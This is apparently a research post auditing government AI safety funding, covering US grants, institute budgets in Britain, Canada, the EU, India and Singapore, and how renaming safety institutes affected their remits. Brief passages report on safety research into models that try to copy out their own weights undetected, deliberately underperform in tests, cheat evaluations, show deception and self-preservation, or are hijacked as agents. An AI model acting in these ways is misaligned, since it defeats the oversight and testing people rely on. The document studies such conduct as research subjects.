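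The total has no separate line for safety. The government's strategic plan for AI research includes a strategy on the safety and security of AI systems, but agencies report funding by research area, not by strategy. Grants for detecting tumours and for detecting deceptive models would both count as AI research. Readers can see from the total that AI research funding is growing, but not whether safety's share is rising or falling.

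The early totals also left out spending by the defence department and the intelligence agencies, which the government withheld for national security reasons because detailed figures could show rivals which capabilities the United States was pursuing. The defence department did publish its own estimate for fiscal 2021, about $0.8 billion for AI research. The research firm Bloomberg Government used a broader definition, counting every defence research programme that mentioned AI, and reached about $5 billion. Neither figure measures safety spending, but the sixfold gap suggests that a safety share based on either would be unreliable.

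### Relevant work without a safety label

A search for safety programmes misses some federal money for AI risk, because agencies provide it under other headings. The clearest way to find this money is to start from published papers and look up the grants listed in their acknowledgements.

| Work | Public payers | Heading | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| What human preferences mean when developers use them to align AI | NSF | Robust Intelligence, a general AI programme | $599,969 |
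| Steering models and monitoring them from the inside | Office of Naval Research, NSF | An optimisation institute and deep learning theory, among others | None for this work |
| Testing AI agents that try to explain how other models work | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), Army Research Laboratory, NSF and others | AIQ, a programme on measuring AI, among others | None for this work |
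| Testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge | Energy Department | National security | None |

The preference project is at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Developers often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and the researchers want to replace the strong assumptions this method makes about those choices. The funding runs from 2025 to 2028, according to *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*, AI Analytics' copy of the NSF record. The project only possibly counts as AI safety, because better use of preferences would also improve ordinary assistants, but a search of safety programmes would miss it.

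An institute's name can reveal little about the research it supports. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) acknowledges TILOS, an NSF institute for large-scale optimisation, and the Navy. The research also used computing time on two NSF-supported systems. Monitoring a model's internal activity is plausibly closer to catastrophic-risk work than anything at the institute with "trustworthy" in its name.

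*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists nine funding sources, including DARPA, the Army, the European Union, the car maker Hyundai and Coefficient Giving, so its funding is harder to divide. Splitting the cost equally among them would be arbitrary, and counting each grant in full would be worse, since most of the grants also pay for other research. Acknowledgements can show that defence money reached a relevant project, but not how much.

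A defence grant can also look like safety research when it is not. The Georgia Tech professor with the $400,000 safety award also has $480,000 from the Army Research Office for autonomous machines with "Possible Humans-on-the-Loop", meaning that people supervise the machines without approving each decision. A search for human oversight would find this grant, but it fails the test because the team is developing algorithms that help machines make decisions in conflict.

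Awards labelled as safe AI research can provide computing time rather than money. In 2024 NSF and the Energy Department selected researchers for a pilot on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to the Drexel Magazine article *Matthew Stamm and Edward Kim*. The aims ranged from making models more accurate to making them less vulnerable to attack. This appears to be the National AI Research Resource pilot, which mainly gives researchers computing time.

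The largest gap in the published figures is for tests of whether AI models help people build weapons. The 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required the Energy Department to develop ways to check models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers. Its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, has tested Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and helped the company build a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. This work clearly passes the primary-purpose test, but the Energy Department has not published what it costs or how many people do it.

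The gap matters because the missing sum could be large. As a rough calculation, 25 scientists at the national laboratories working full time on such tests, at $400,000 each with overheads, would cost $10 million a year. That equals the yearly budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and is more than any estimate above for the relevant part of it. The real number of scientists could be five or a hundred. It is sensible to keep the test results secret, since a list of what models get wrong about weapons could help people who would misuse it, but that reason hardly applies to a single spending total. GAO can see classified budgets and could ask each agency for its total, much as it once asked five of them for their nanotechnology projects.

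## How do other governments' AI safety budgets compare once unpacked?

In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations surveyed the network of AI safety institutes and listed each institute's funding. That September, *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), a post by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, charted the survey's totals in US dollars. The group argued that the United States had announced less for its institute than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore, although the United States invests far more in AI.

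The group disclosed that its chart spread the EU's money over five years, because the survey gave no period for it, and left out France and Japan, which had announced no budgets. It also admitted that the American figure was "middling at best" on an annual basis. The annual comparison matters more than the headline because the American $10 million was for one year and the Canadian money was for five.

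The table repeats the calculation with exchange rates from about the time of the chart (£1 = $1.33, €1 = $1.11 and C$1 = $0.74) and the survey's conversion for Singapore.

| Government | Announced | Period | Total in US$ | Per year in US$ | Does the row survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £100m | About two years | 133m | 67m | Yes |
| US | $10m | One year | 10m | 10m | Yes |
| EU | €46.5m | None stated | 52m | 10m over five years, 26m over two | No |
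| Canada | C$50m | Five years | 37m | 7m | Yes |
| Singapore | S$50m | Set-up grant from 2022 | 37m | 7m over five years | No |
| France, Japan | Nothing | – | – | – | No figure to test |

The United States has by far the smallest total of these governments, but its annual spending is about level with the EU's and higher than Canada's and Singapore's. The comparison with the EU assumes that the EU's money lasts five years. The EU spends more per year unless its money lasts longer than about five years and two months.

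Britain's first place is safer, even though the survey describes its funding in two ways. The summary lists £100 million "secured until 2030", while the funding section lists an initial £100 million plus a promise to keep yearly funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030. Taken literally, the summary implies about £14 million a year over seven years, roughly a quarter of the £60 million that DSIT now plans. That would still put Britain ahead of the United States and Canada.

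The EU figure is unusable because it has no time period and the Commission took the money from existing budgets. Singapore's is unusable because the grant predates the institute. That leaves usable figures for three of the seven governments.

The chart also compared each budget with private investment in AI. The ratio shows how much a government spends on safety relative to the size of its industry, but is a poor guide to how much research the money buys, because testing a model for bioweapons knowledge probably costs about the same in Ottawa as in Washington.

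### Canada

Canada's 2024 budget gave its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years. The institute opened that November as an office in the federal industry department. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes two streams of research. CIFAR runs one, in which researchers propose their own topics. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, runs the other, in which the government directs the projects.

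CIFAR's agreement is worth C$27 million from November 2024 to March 2029, or about C$6.1 million a year. The other C$23 million presumably covers the research council's projects, the office and its international work, but the briefing gives no breakdown.

An auditor working only from the official record could classify all of the C$27 million as AI safety spending or all of it as adoption support. In the public grants database, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes the agreement as research on AI safety and AI risks. The same entry gives the purpose of the programme behind the agreement, which includes "commercialisation, and adoption and deployment".

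The programme's directors said they would start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). A low relevant share would match that plan.

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR "deployed" C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. This is almost certainly the value of the awards, not the amount researchers had spent, because it exactly matches the sum of ten Catalyst Grants of C$100,000 and two Solution Networks of C$700,000, and the networks have two years to use their money. In early 2026 CIFAR added eight Catalyst projects, worth just over C$1 million, and four grants under the Alignment Project, worth C$660,000 for the first year. The total so far is about C$4.1 million for 24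 projects, or 15 percent of the agreement's value after 32 percent of its term.

Some of the difference may pay for CIFAR's staff or for Canada's national AI institutes. Davidson's review also credits the programme with a project on companion chatbots at Mila, the Montreal institute, and a study of 11 leading models at Toronto's Vector Institute, neither of which is among the 12 projects.

The table classifies 20 of the 24 projects. It relies on the descriptions of the 2025 Catalyst Grants in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) and of the 2026 grants in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026). *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) covers the two networks. The four projects not in the table are the Alignment Project grants, two of which clearly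 pass the primary-purpose test and two of which might.

| Project | Round | Category | Catastrophic-risk work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that detects foreign influence campaigns | Catalyst 2025 | Fairness and social effects | No |
| Defences against tampering with knowledge graphs | Catalyst 2025 | Ordinary cybersecurity | No |
| Finding the hidden reasons behind a model's answers, to monitor AI agents | Catalyst 2025 | Loss of control and alignment | Possibly |
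| Privacy and explicit images in image generators | Catalyst 2025 | Fairness and social effects | No |
| Alignment through debate and reasoning about norms | Catalyst 2025 | Loss of control and alignment | Possibly |
| Automated search for ways to attack language models | Catalyst 2025 | General model evaluation | Possibly |
| Safety systems for self-driving chemistry laboratories | Catalyst 2025 | Standards and measurement | No |
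| Safety testing for AI in robots, cars and software | Catalyst 2025 | General model evaluation | No |
| Helping programmers keep control of AI coding tools | Catalyst 2025 | Adoption support | No |
| Formal rules that limit what AI agents do | Catalyst 2025 | Loss of control and alignment | Possibly |
| Synthetic evidence in courts | Network | Fairness and social effects | No |
| Dialect bias | Network | Fairness and social effects | No |
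| Correcting misinformation and teaching AI literacy | Catalyst 2026 | Fairness and social effects | No |
| Indigenous community governance of AI | Catalyst 2026 | Fairness and social effects | No |
| Democratic alignment through economic theory | Catalyst 2026 | Loss of control and alignment | Possibly |
| Effects of repeated chatbot use on political attitudes | Catalyst 2026 | Fairness and social effects | No |
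| Giving models a sense of social context | Catalyst 2026 | Fairness and social effects | No |
| Economics of certifying AI for professional roles | Catalyst 2026 | Standards and measurement | No |
| "Performative empathy and deceptive alignment" | Catalyst 2026 | Fairness and social effects | No |
| Safeguards against AI persuasion in public consultations | Catalyst 2026 | Fairness and social effects | No |

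None of these 20 projects clearly passes, but five might. With the four Alignment Project grants included, 8 to 29 percent of the C$4.1 million is relevant, as are 8 to 38 percent of the projects. The upper figures differ because the two networks, the largest awards, are both about social effects, a category that receives about 58 percent of the money.

A keyword search of the titles would have been misleading here. Alignment researchers use "deceptive alignment" for a model that behaves well in training to protect hidden aims, but the project with that phrase in its title studies whether a chatbot's displays of sympathy lead people to trust it too much in health care. The grant for finding hidden reasons has a less alarming title, but it has the best claim of the 20 to be alignment research. Its leader, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a guardrail that monitors AI agents.

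Three of the 2026 projects, on political attitudes, empathy and public consultations, study how AI systems win people's trust or change their minds. AISI's human-influence research was counted as "possibly" in the estimate of its in-house work. Counting these three projects the same way would raise the upper end to 38 percent of the money, but all three concern voters, patients or citizens rather than the people who supervise AI systems.

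The research council's stream had 13 projects by the time of the ministerial briefing, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. Only the work on agents looks like it could count as research on loss of control, and the briefing has no funding amounts, so this stream can't narrow the range.

In June 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched a national AI strategy that would expand the institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* puts the expansion at C$50 million, for tracking risks, research and evaluations of models. The institute's original budget was also C$50 million, but the word "expand" suggests that this money is new. The strategy doesn't state a period. If the money were spread over five years, it would double the institute's budget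 to C$20 million a year. The strategy also includes C$50 million to help artists use AI and C$200 million for a programme to improve health.

**LawZero.** Canada's biggest commitment to AI safety went to a body outside the institute. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced C$300 million for LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, as described by Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The figure in the press release from LawZero (2026) is "up to" C$300 million, which makes it a ceiling. Canada's part is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to Yoon (2026), in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*

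LawZero's research clearly passes the test. LawZero is building an AI system to monitor and restrain other AI agents, because its founders think current models already show deception and self-preservation. Some of the money will pay for computing in Canada and an office in Berlin. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also defended the grant as a way to strengthen the country's sovereign AI capacity. If a project passes, its computing counts too, whatever reasons ministers give for funding it. But an auditor should check later that LawZero is the one using the machines.

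With the grant, Canada will spend about C$50 million a year, or $37 million at the rate used above, if the C$150 million and the second C$50 million each last five years. That is five times its figure in the first table and would put it second to Britain. A comparison limited to institutes would miss C$30 million of that annual spending. Germany, which neither published comparison lists, has promised LawZero more than twice what the EU's AI Office had at its launch.

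Some announcements involve no money. In October 2026 Canada and Britain renewed a partnership between their institutes. They plan to share information and standards work, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) gives no sum. An auditor should enter it as zero, because the staff time will come out of budgets that the totals already include.

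### The European Union

The AI Office opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission's digital directorate, and its largest task is to enforce the EU's AI law. The Centre for Future Generations concluded that the Office isn't really a safety institute. The Commission gave it that role only when the network of safety institutes formed, and more than 100 days after the Office launched, its safety unit still had no head.

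The Office started with five units, one of them for AI safety. The others covered legal compliance, research and robotics, innovation policy, and AI for public benefit. Splitting the €46.5 million evenly would give the safety unit €9.3 million. That is only a rough guide, since a unit that tests models may need more money than one that writes guidance. The Commission pays its officials from a general staff budget, so the Office's actual spending is hard to separate from the rest of the directorate's.

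The testing contracts are easier to classify. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, in six lots. The lots on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and on loss of control clearly pass the test. Those on cyber offence, harmful manipulation and tools for evaluating AI agents might, and the one on sociotechnical risks probably doesn't. If the lots were equal in value, the relevant share would be 33 to 83 percent, or €3 million to €7.5 million. These figures describe what the Commission asked for, and awards can differ a lot from a call, as they did in NSF's programme.

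The EU's research programmes use "trustworthy" much as Responsible AI UK uses "responsible". TAILOR, a network of laboratories that received about €12 million from 2020, worked on explaining AI decisions, fairness, privacy, robustness and sustainability. Its relevant share is probably close to zero. A later network, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, studies robustness, privacy and human oversight, with test cases such as health care, self-driving cars and robots. Its relevant share could be higher because of the work on oversight, but the test cases suggest a focus on ordinary product safety.

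The largest EU item with "testing" in its name is adoption support and has little to do with dangerous models. The Commission and member states put more than €220 million over five years into Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where companies try out AI products for farms, hospitals, factories and cities. That is more than 20 times the value of the safety tender.

### India

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million), or about $1.25 billion, over five years. The part called Safe and Trusted AI received ₹20.46 crore, about $2.5 million, or 0.2 percent of the total. Computing received ₹4,563 crore, more than 220 times as much.

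The mission has also spent more slowly than it planned. The government first budgeted about ₹550 crore for 2024–25 and cut this to ₹173 crore during the year. A five-year total is therefore a weak guide to spending in any one year, though the safety part may not have shrunk by the same proportion.

The first eight projects, chosen in 2024, cover machine unlearning, synthetic data, bias, explainability, privacy, ethical certification, algorithm audits and a governance testing framework. Of the five added in 2025, three detect deepfakes, one looks for gender bias in language models for farming, and one tests generative AI for security weaknesses.

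Among the 13 projects, only machine unlearning, which removes something a model has already learned, might count as catastrophic-risk work. Developers could use it to delete knowledge of pathogens, though they more often discuss using it to remove personal data and copyrighted text. Catastrophic-risk work therefore makes up 0 to 8 percent of the projects. India announced a safety institute under the same heading in January 2025. The institute is to be spread across existing universities and research bodies, so much of its cost will probably appear in their budgets.

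### Singapore

Singapore's S$50 million went to the Digital Trust Centre, which opened at Nanyang Technological University in June 2022. The centre originally researched technology that helps people trust digital systems, such as methods for sharing data without revealing personal details. The government made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024.

Part of the grant must therefore have been spent before the institute existed. If the centre planned to spend S$10 million a year for five years, it would have spent about S$20 million by mid-2024 and had S$30 million left. Some of that would also have gone to finishing the earlier work, so S$30 million is best read as a rough upper limit for the institute on that schedule. The Centre for Future Generations could not establish how much remained.

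The institute researches three areas: testing and evaluation, safe model design, and content assurance, which means ways to show where content came from and whether AI made it. Content assurance belongs under social effects. The other two could include work on catastrophic risk, and by the time of the survey Singapore had already had a frontier model probed for weaknesses. If spending were split evenly across the three areas, the share for catastrophic risk could be anywhere from 0 to 67 percent, which is too wide a range to be useful. A list of the centre's projects and their funding would narrow it.

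### Japan, South Korea, Australia and France

| Country | Public budget | What the body does |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | "Unclear" in the 2024 survey | Works on how to evaluate AI, possible standards and international coordination, inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| South Korea | Absent from both comparisons | Evaluates AI risks and does policy research, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
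| Australia | A$29.9m, announced in December 2025 | Monitors and tests advanced AI and advises regulators |
| France | "Unclear" in the 2024 survey | Coordinates existing bodies, including the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and the cybersecurity agency |

The gaps for Japan, South Korea and France date from 2024, and newer documents may fill some of them. The host bodies' accounts are the best places to look, since none of the three institutes is a standalone body. France's national institute for evaluating AI and its security is the least separate. It was set up in 2025 without creating a new legal entity, so it may have no separate budget. Australia has a new body with its own budget figure and also contributes to the Alignment Project.

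### Why the totals can't be added

The five totals in the first table add up to about $269 million, but that sum is not a world figure for AI safety. It combines one year of American funding with five years of Canadian funding and includes Singaporean funding from before the institute existed. The three rows that remain after unpacking add up to about $84 million a year and cover only Britain, the United States and Canada.

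"$50 million" is a different amount in Canadian, Singaporean and American reports because each country uses its own dollar. The "$300 million" in headlines about LawZero is in Canadian dollars, or about US$220 million. Also, market exchange rates understate how much research a budget buys in countries with low salaries. India's $2.5 million probably buys three or four times as much local research time as the same sum would in the United States.

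The host bodies distort the totals in the other direction. A government that hires 50 new scientists for an institute reports millions in new spending, but one that asks 50 scientists at an existing laboratory to work on AI safety may report nothing, although the work and the cost are the same. France and Japan could therefore be spending a good deal that comparisons miss, while the EU's €46.5 million appears as a new budget although the Commission moved it from elsewhere.

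Some money also appears in two totals, as Canada's Alignment Project grants can. According to Brooks, CIFAR's network on dialect bias receives part of its C$700,000 from Canada's International Development Research Centre, which funds research for poorer countries. That part could count as both foreign aid and AI safety spending.

Regulators' budgets are the hardest to compare with the others. An EU official who checks whether a company has filed the right documents may do more to prevent a disaster than a research grant would, but adding the AI Office's budget to that of CIFAR's programme would mix the cost of regulation with the cost of research. The €9 million tender is the EU spending most like what AISI and CAISI buy, so it makes a better comparison than the Office's whole budget.

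## Did renaming the safety institutes change what they fund?

Since February 2025, Britain's institute, its American counterpart and the international network they belong to have all dropped the word "safety" from their names. Some critics saw this as a retreat from safety work, while the British government promised that the work would not change. Neither government publishes how its institute divides its money, so budget totals can't show who is right.

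When a safety institute gets a new name, officials may have relabelled the same work, narrowed the institute's remit, or moved money to a different purpose. The last two can happen together, since dropping a topic frees money for something else. Relabelling doesn't change the share of the budget spent on catastrophic risk, but narrowing the remit raises that share if the dropped topic had nothing to do with catastrophe.

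| Evidence | Same work, new heading | Narrower remit | Money moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | Same topics | A topic disappears | New topics take up most of the space |
| Grant calls | Same questions | Calls omit the dropped topic | Calls ask for a different kind of research |
| Job notices | Same teams hire | One team stops hiring | New teams hire while older ones shrink |
| Publications | Same mix | Papers on one topic dry up | The mix shifts over a year or two |
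| Staff departures | Ordinary turnover | Specialists in one topic leave | Departures cluster in the teams losing money |

Hiring is better evidence of what an institute funds than its agenda, because an institute can easily rewrite its agenda but has to pay the people it hires. Publications lag behind both. An institute would probably change its work as the models it tests become more capable, even if it kept its name, so a comparison of its work before and after the renaming needs to allow for that.

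### Britain, February 2025

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) is the best record of the institute's plans before it was renamed. In it, ministers planned tests in four areas: abilities that help malicious users, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. They also wrote that safety and security were both in scope, so security was part of the institute's job from the beginning.

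Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change". According to the same release, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both statements can be true only if the institute had done very little on bias. If so, ministers dropped planned work rather than an existing programme. Counting the institute's papers on bias from before February 2025 would be a simple way to check.

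Ten days later Kyle told the committee chair which programmes would take over the dropped subjects. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, another DSIT scheme, would cover bias, as would the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are safe to adopt. He also kept loss of control in the remit, although the press release had not mentioned it. He wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country should not ignore them.

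The table compares the 2023 plans with *Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published after the renaming and the trade body techUK (2025) summarised that May.

| Planned in 2023 | Closest match in the 2025 agenda |
|---|---|
| Help with cyber attacks, biology and chemistry | Cyber misuse, dual-use science |
| Strength of safeguards | Safeguard analysis |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems |
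| Manipulation, persuasion and psychological effects | Human influence |
| Effects on democracy and trust in institutions | Partly human influence, partly societal resilience |
| Bias, discrimination and privacy | None |
| – | Criminal misuse, with its own team |
| – | Risks from wide use of AI, such as overreliance and job losses |

The loss-of-control work looks more substantial after the renaming. By the time of the agenda, the institute had built 50 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, a model doing a legitimate task tries to smuggle out a copy of its own weights without another model noticing. The researchers also planned to study models that deliberately underperform in tests, which could hide a dangerous ability until after release. The AI Security Institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* has chapters on loss of control and on societal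 impacts.

Grant calls support the same conclusion. The institute designed the Systemic Safety Grants before it changed its name, and an estimated 0 to 25 percent of those projects concern catastrophic risk. For the Alignment Project, which it launched five months after the change, the estimate is 60 to 100 percent. The new name probably didn't cause the difference, because the earlier scheme was meant to cover what the institute's own staff did not. Still, anyone who expected the focus on "security" to displace alignment research would have predicted a decrease.

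Job notices are some evidence that money moved. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the institute was advertising for someone to lead its criminal misuse work and for an engineer to study how AI agents could assist criminals. Most of that work concerns fraud and abuse, which fail the primary-purpose test.

The only relevant evidence on staff departures suggests continuity. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced in a progress report that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was joining to lead its societal impacts work, and AISI still listed him as research director after the renaming. But he may be leading different research now.

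A rough calculation limits how far the relevant share can have moved. Suppose the institute had split its testing money evenly between the four areas of 2023, and the societal area's quarter evenly between its six listed topics. Bias, discrimination and privacy would have received half of that quarter, or about 12 percent of the total. If all of that went to the criminal misuse team, the relevant share stayed the same, because neither use counts as relevant. If all of it went to weapons and loss of control, the share rose by about 12 percentage points. The share fell only if the criminal misuse team took money from work that does count, and a team costing 5 percent of the budget could have lowered it by at most five points.

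These changes are all small compared with the uncertainty in the relevant share, which is somewhere between 40 and 80 percent of the in-house budget. The share most likely stayed about the same or rose a little.

### The two British readings

Critics were mostly right about the institute's remit. When ministers launched it, they promised it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, pointed out that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the scope and that it was unclear who would now deal with it. In the same article, Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking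 charity Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". In his letter, Kyle did assign bias to a challenge fund for fairness tools, but that fund can't test a frontier model before its release, as the institute can.

The institute still studies some social harms. It set up a societal resilience team to monitor how people use AI, and gives the disruption of schools as one example of such harm. It also studies emotional attachment to chatbots. Ministers removed the part of its work on social harms that dealt with unfair treatment of particular groups.

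Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, gave the opposite reading on the day, saying that the focus "from the start has been on security" and that the scientists had always evaluated serious risks. The agenda mostly supports him, but "sharpened" is too generous a description of the change. Ministers dropped some ordinary harms, such as biased hiring tools, and added others, such as scams, that are no closer to catastrophe.

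A third objection concerned the quality of the UK institute's evaluations, which an audit of spending purposes would not assess. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, worried about the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could approve military uses of AI too early, and called for evaluations insulated from industry partnerships. The press release that gave the UK institute's new name also announced a government partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

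An institute's remit can also change without a change of name. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that Kyle had proposed shifting the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, towards national security, defence and sovereignty (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*). In the same answer, she described AISI as researching "the risks posed by advanced AI" and did not mention a narrower scope. The Turing Institute may therefore have faced a bigger change than the renamed AISI.

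### The United States, June 2025

The American institute's strategy of May 2024 had three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread its practices, and to support the institutions and communities that coordinate on it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced the name and the goals together. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the new centre six tasks, in this order:

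1. Write guidelines on security and help industry with voluntary standards.
2. Sign agreements with developers and test models for national security risks.
3. Assess American and foreign AI, and the state of international competition.
4. Look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.
5. Coordinate testing with defence, energy, intelligence and other agencies.
6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

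The second task is the only one that clearly covers catastrophic risk, and Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control isn't on the list. The word "demonstrable" could exclude it, since nobody can demonstrate such an event in advance, or include it, since researchers can demonstrate a model evading oversight in a test. The centre later published research on agents that cheat in evaluations, so staff evidently had some freedom in what they studied.

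There is also good evidence of relabelling. NIST's slides from March 2026 credit CAISI with a January 2025 technical post on how attackers hijack AI agents. CAISI only got that name in June 2025, so NIST was counting the old institute's research as the new centre's, and the work on agent hijacking continued after the change.

Other work was new, however, and the budget stayed at about $10 million. On the shares assumed earlier, the rapid tests of Chinese models and the workshops on adoption take a fifth of CAISI's money. If both began with the new remit, removing them and scaling up everything else gives an earlier share relevant to catastrophe of 25 to 63 percent, compared with 20 to 50 percent today. So the share probably fell by five to 13 points, unless the old institute spent that fifth on something equally remote from catastrophe.

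Commentators disagreed about which part of the change mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". His group lobbies for the centre's funding, so it had reason to stress continuity. In a July opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) argued that the change marked a pivot from reducing long-term risk to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported a stronger focus on the potential of commercial AI alongside continued safety evaluation. Nextgov's account best fits the funding. Carvao's better describes the aims, because the sixth task would have made no sense under the old strategy.

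### The second American renaming

Events at the centre in 2026 may matter more than the 2025 change. Its director left within days of starting in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre has also lost other staff and stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story).

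In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Trump had said in late September that he would rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has since adopted the term, although some experts find it more aspirational than accurate. Nobody has announced any change to the centre's tasks, so the new name looks like pure relabelling.

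The change in who directs the staff is more serious. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to its science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. For an auditor, the immediate problem is that two of the five tests in the first table are nearly useless without publications, because departures alone don't show what the remaining staff do.

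### The international network

Institutes from ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Their mission statement listed four priorities: researching the risks of advanced AI, developing common testing methods, sharing guidance on interpreting tests, and including countries at every level of development (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

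In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the pace of AI development and the network's evolving priorities. Britain became coordinator, and the ten members stayed the same. The trade news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

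Here the new name describes the work better than the old one. The network's first best-practice document, finished by its Seoul meeting in 2026, covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members also published papers on testing whole systems, on what evaluators should disclose, and on setting priorities when resources are short. Of these, only the Canadian paper on disclosure mentions mass-casualty weapons, as a reason to keep some test data secret. All of this work belongs under general evaluation or standards.

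The remit therefore seems to have narrowed to the testing and guidance parts of the 2024 statement. The renaming can't have moved much money, because neither the founding statement nor the renaming announcement mentions a budget, and members presumably pay for their own staff and travel.

### What a new name does to a data series

Someone who tracks safety spending by searching budget records for "AI safety" would have seen much of it disappear from the results in 2025. Suppose a government funds a safety institute, a grant scheme called "AI safety research" and some ordinary cyber defence that it labels "AI security". At the end of the first year, it replaces "safety" with "security" in the institute's name and raises the institute's budget.

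| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | £50m | £55m | +10% |
| Grants for AI safety research | £10m | £12m | +20% |
| Ordinary cyber defence | £40m | £40m | 0% |
| **Total found by searching "AI safety"** | £60m | £12m | −80% |
| **Total found by searching "AI safety", then both terms in year 2** | £60m | £107m | +78% |
| **Total found by searching both terms in both years** | £100m | £107m | +7% |
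| **Institute and grants, under any name** | £60m | £67m | +12% |

A search for "safety" alone shows an 80 percent fall in a year when spending rose by 12 percent. Adding "security" only from the second year, to match the new name, shows a large increase instead, but most of it is cyber defence spending that already existed in the first year. Searching for both terms in every year gets the direction right but overstates the level of spending by more than half.

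Real records are messier because names don't change everywhere on the same day, as the old name in DSIT's payment files showed. The draft bill that would write the American centre into law calls it the "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in the main text and the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" in the table of contents (US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026)). If Congress passes it in that form, the centre could have a fourth name in a little over three years. The British body has already had four names. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* traces it from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute, with its purpose unchanged.

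Renaming can also make older records misleading. In 2017 NIST published a web page as its overview of artificial intelligence. The page is now titled *Super intelligence*, and NIST last edited it on 30 September 2026. A researcher who searches current page titles for "artificial intelligence" will miss it, and one who does find it could wrongly conclude that NIST had an overview of superintelligence in 2017. Anyone building a time series should save dated copies of the records as they go.

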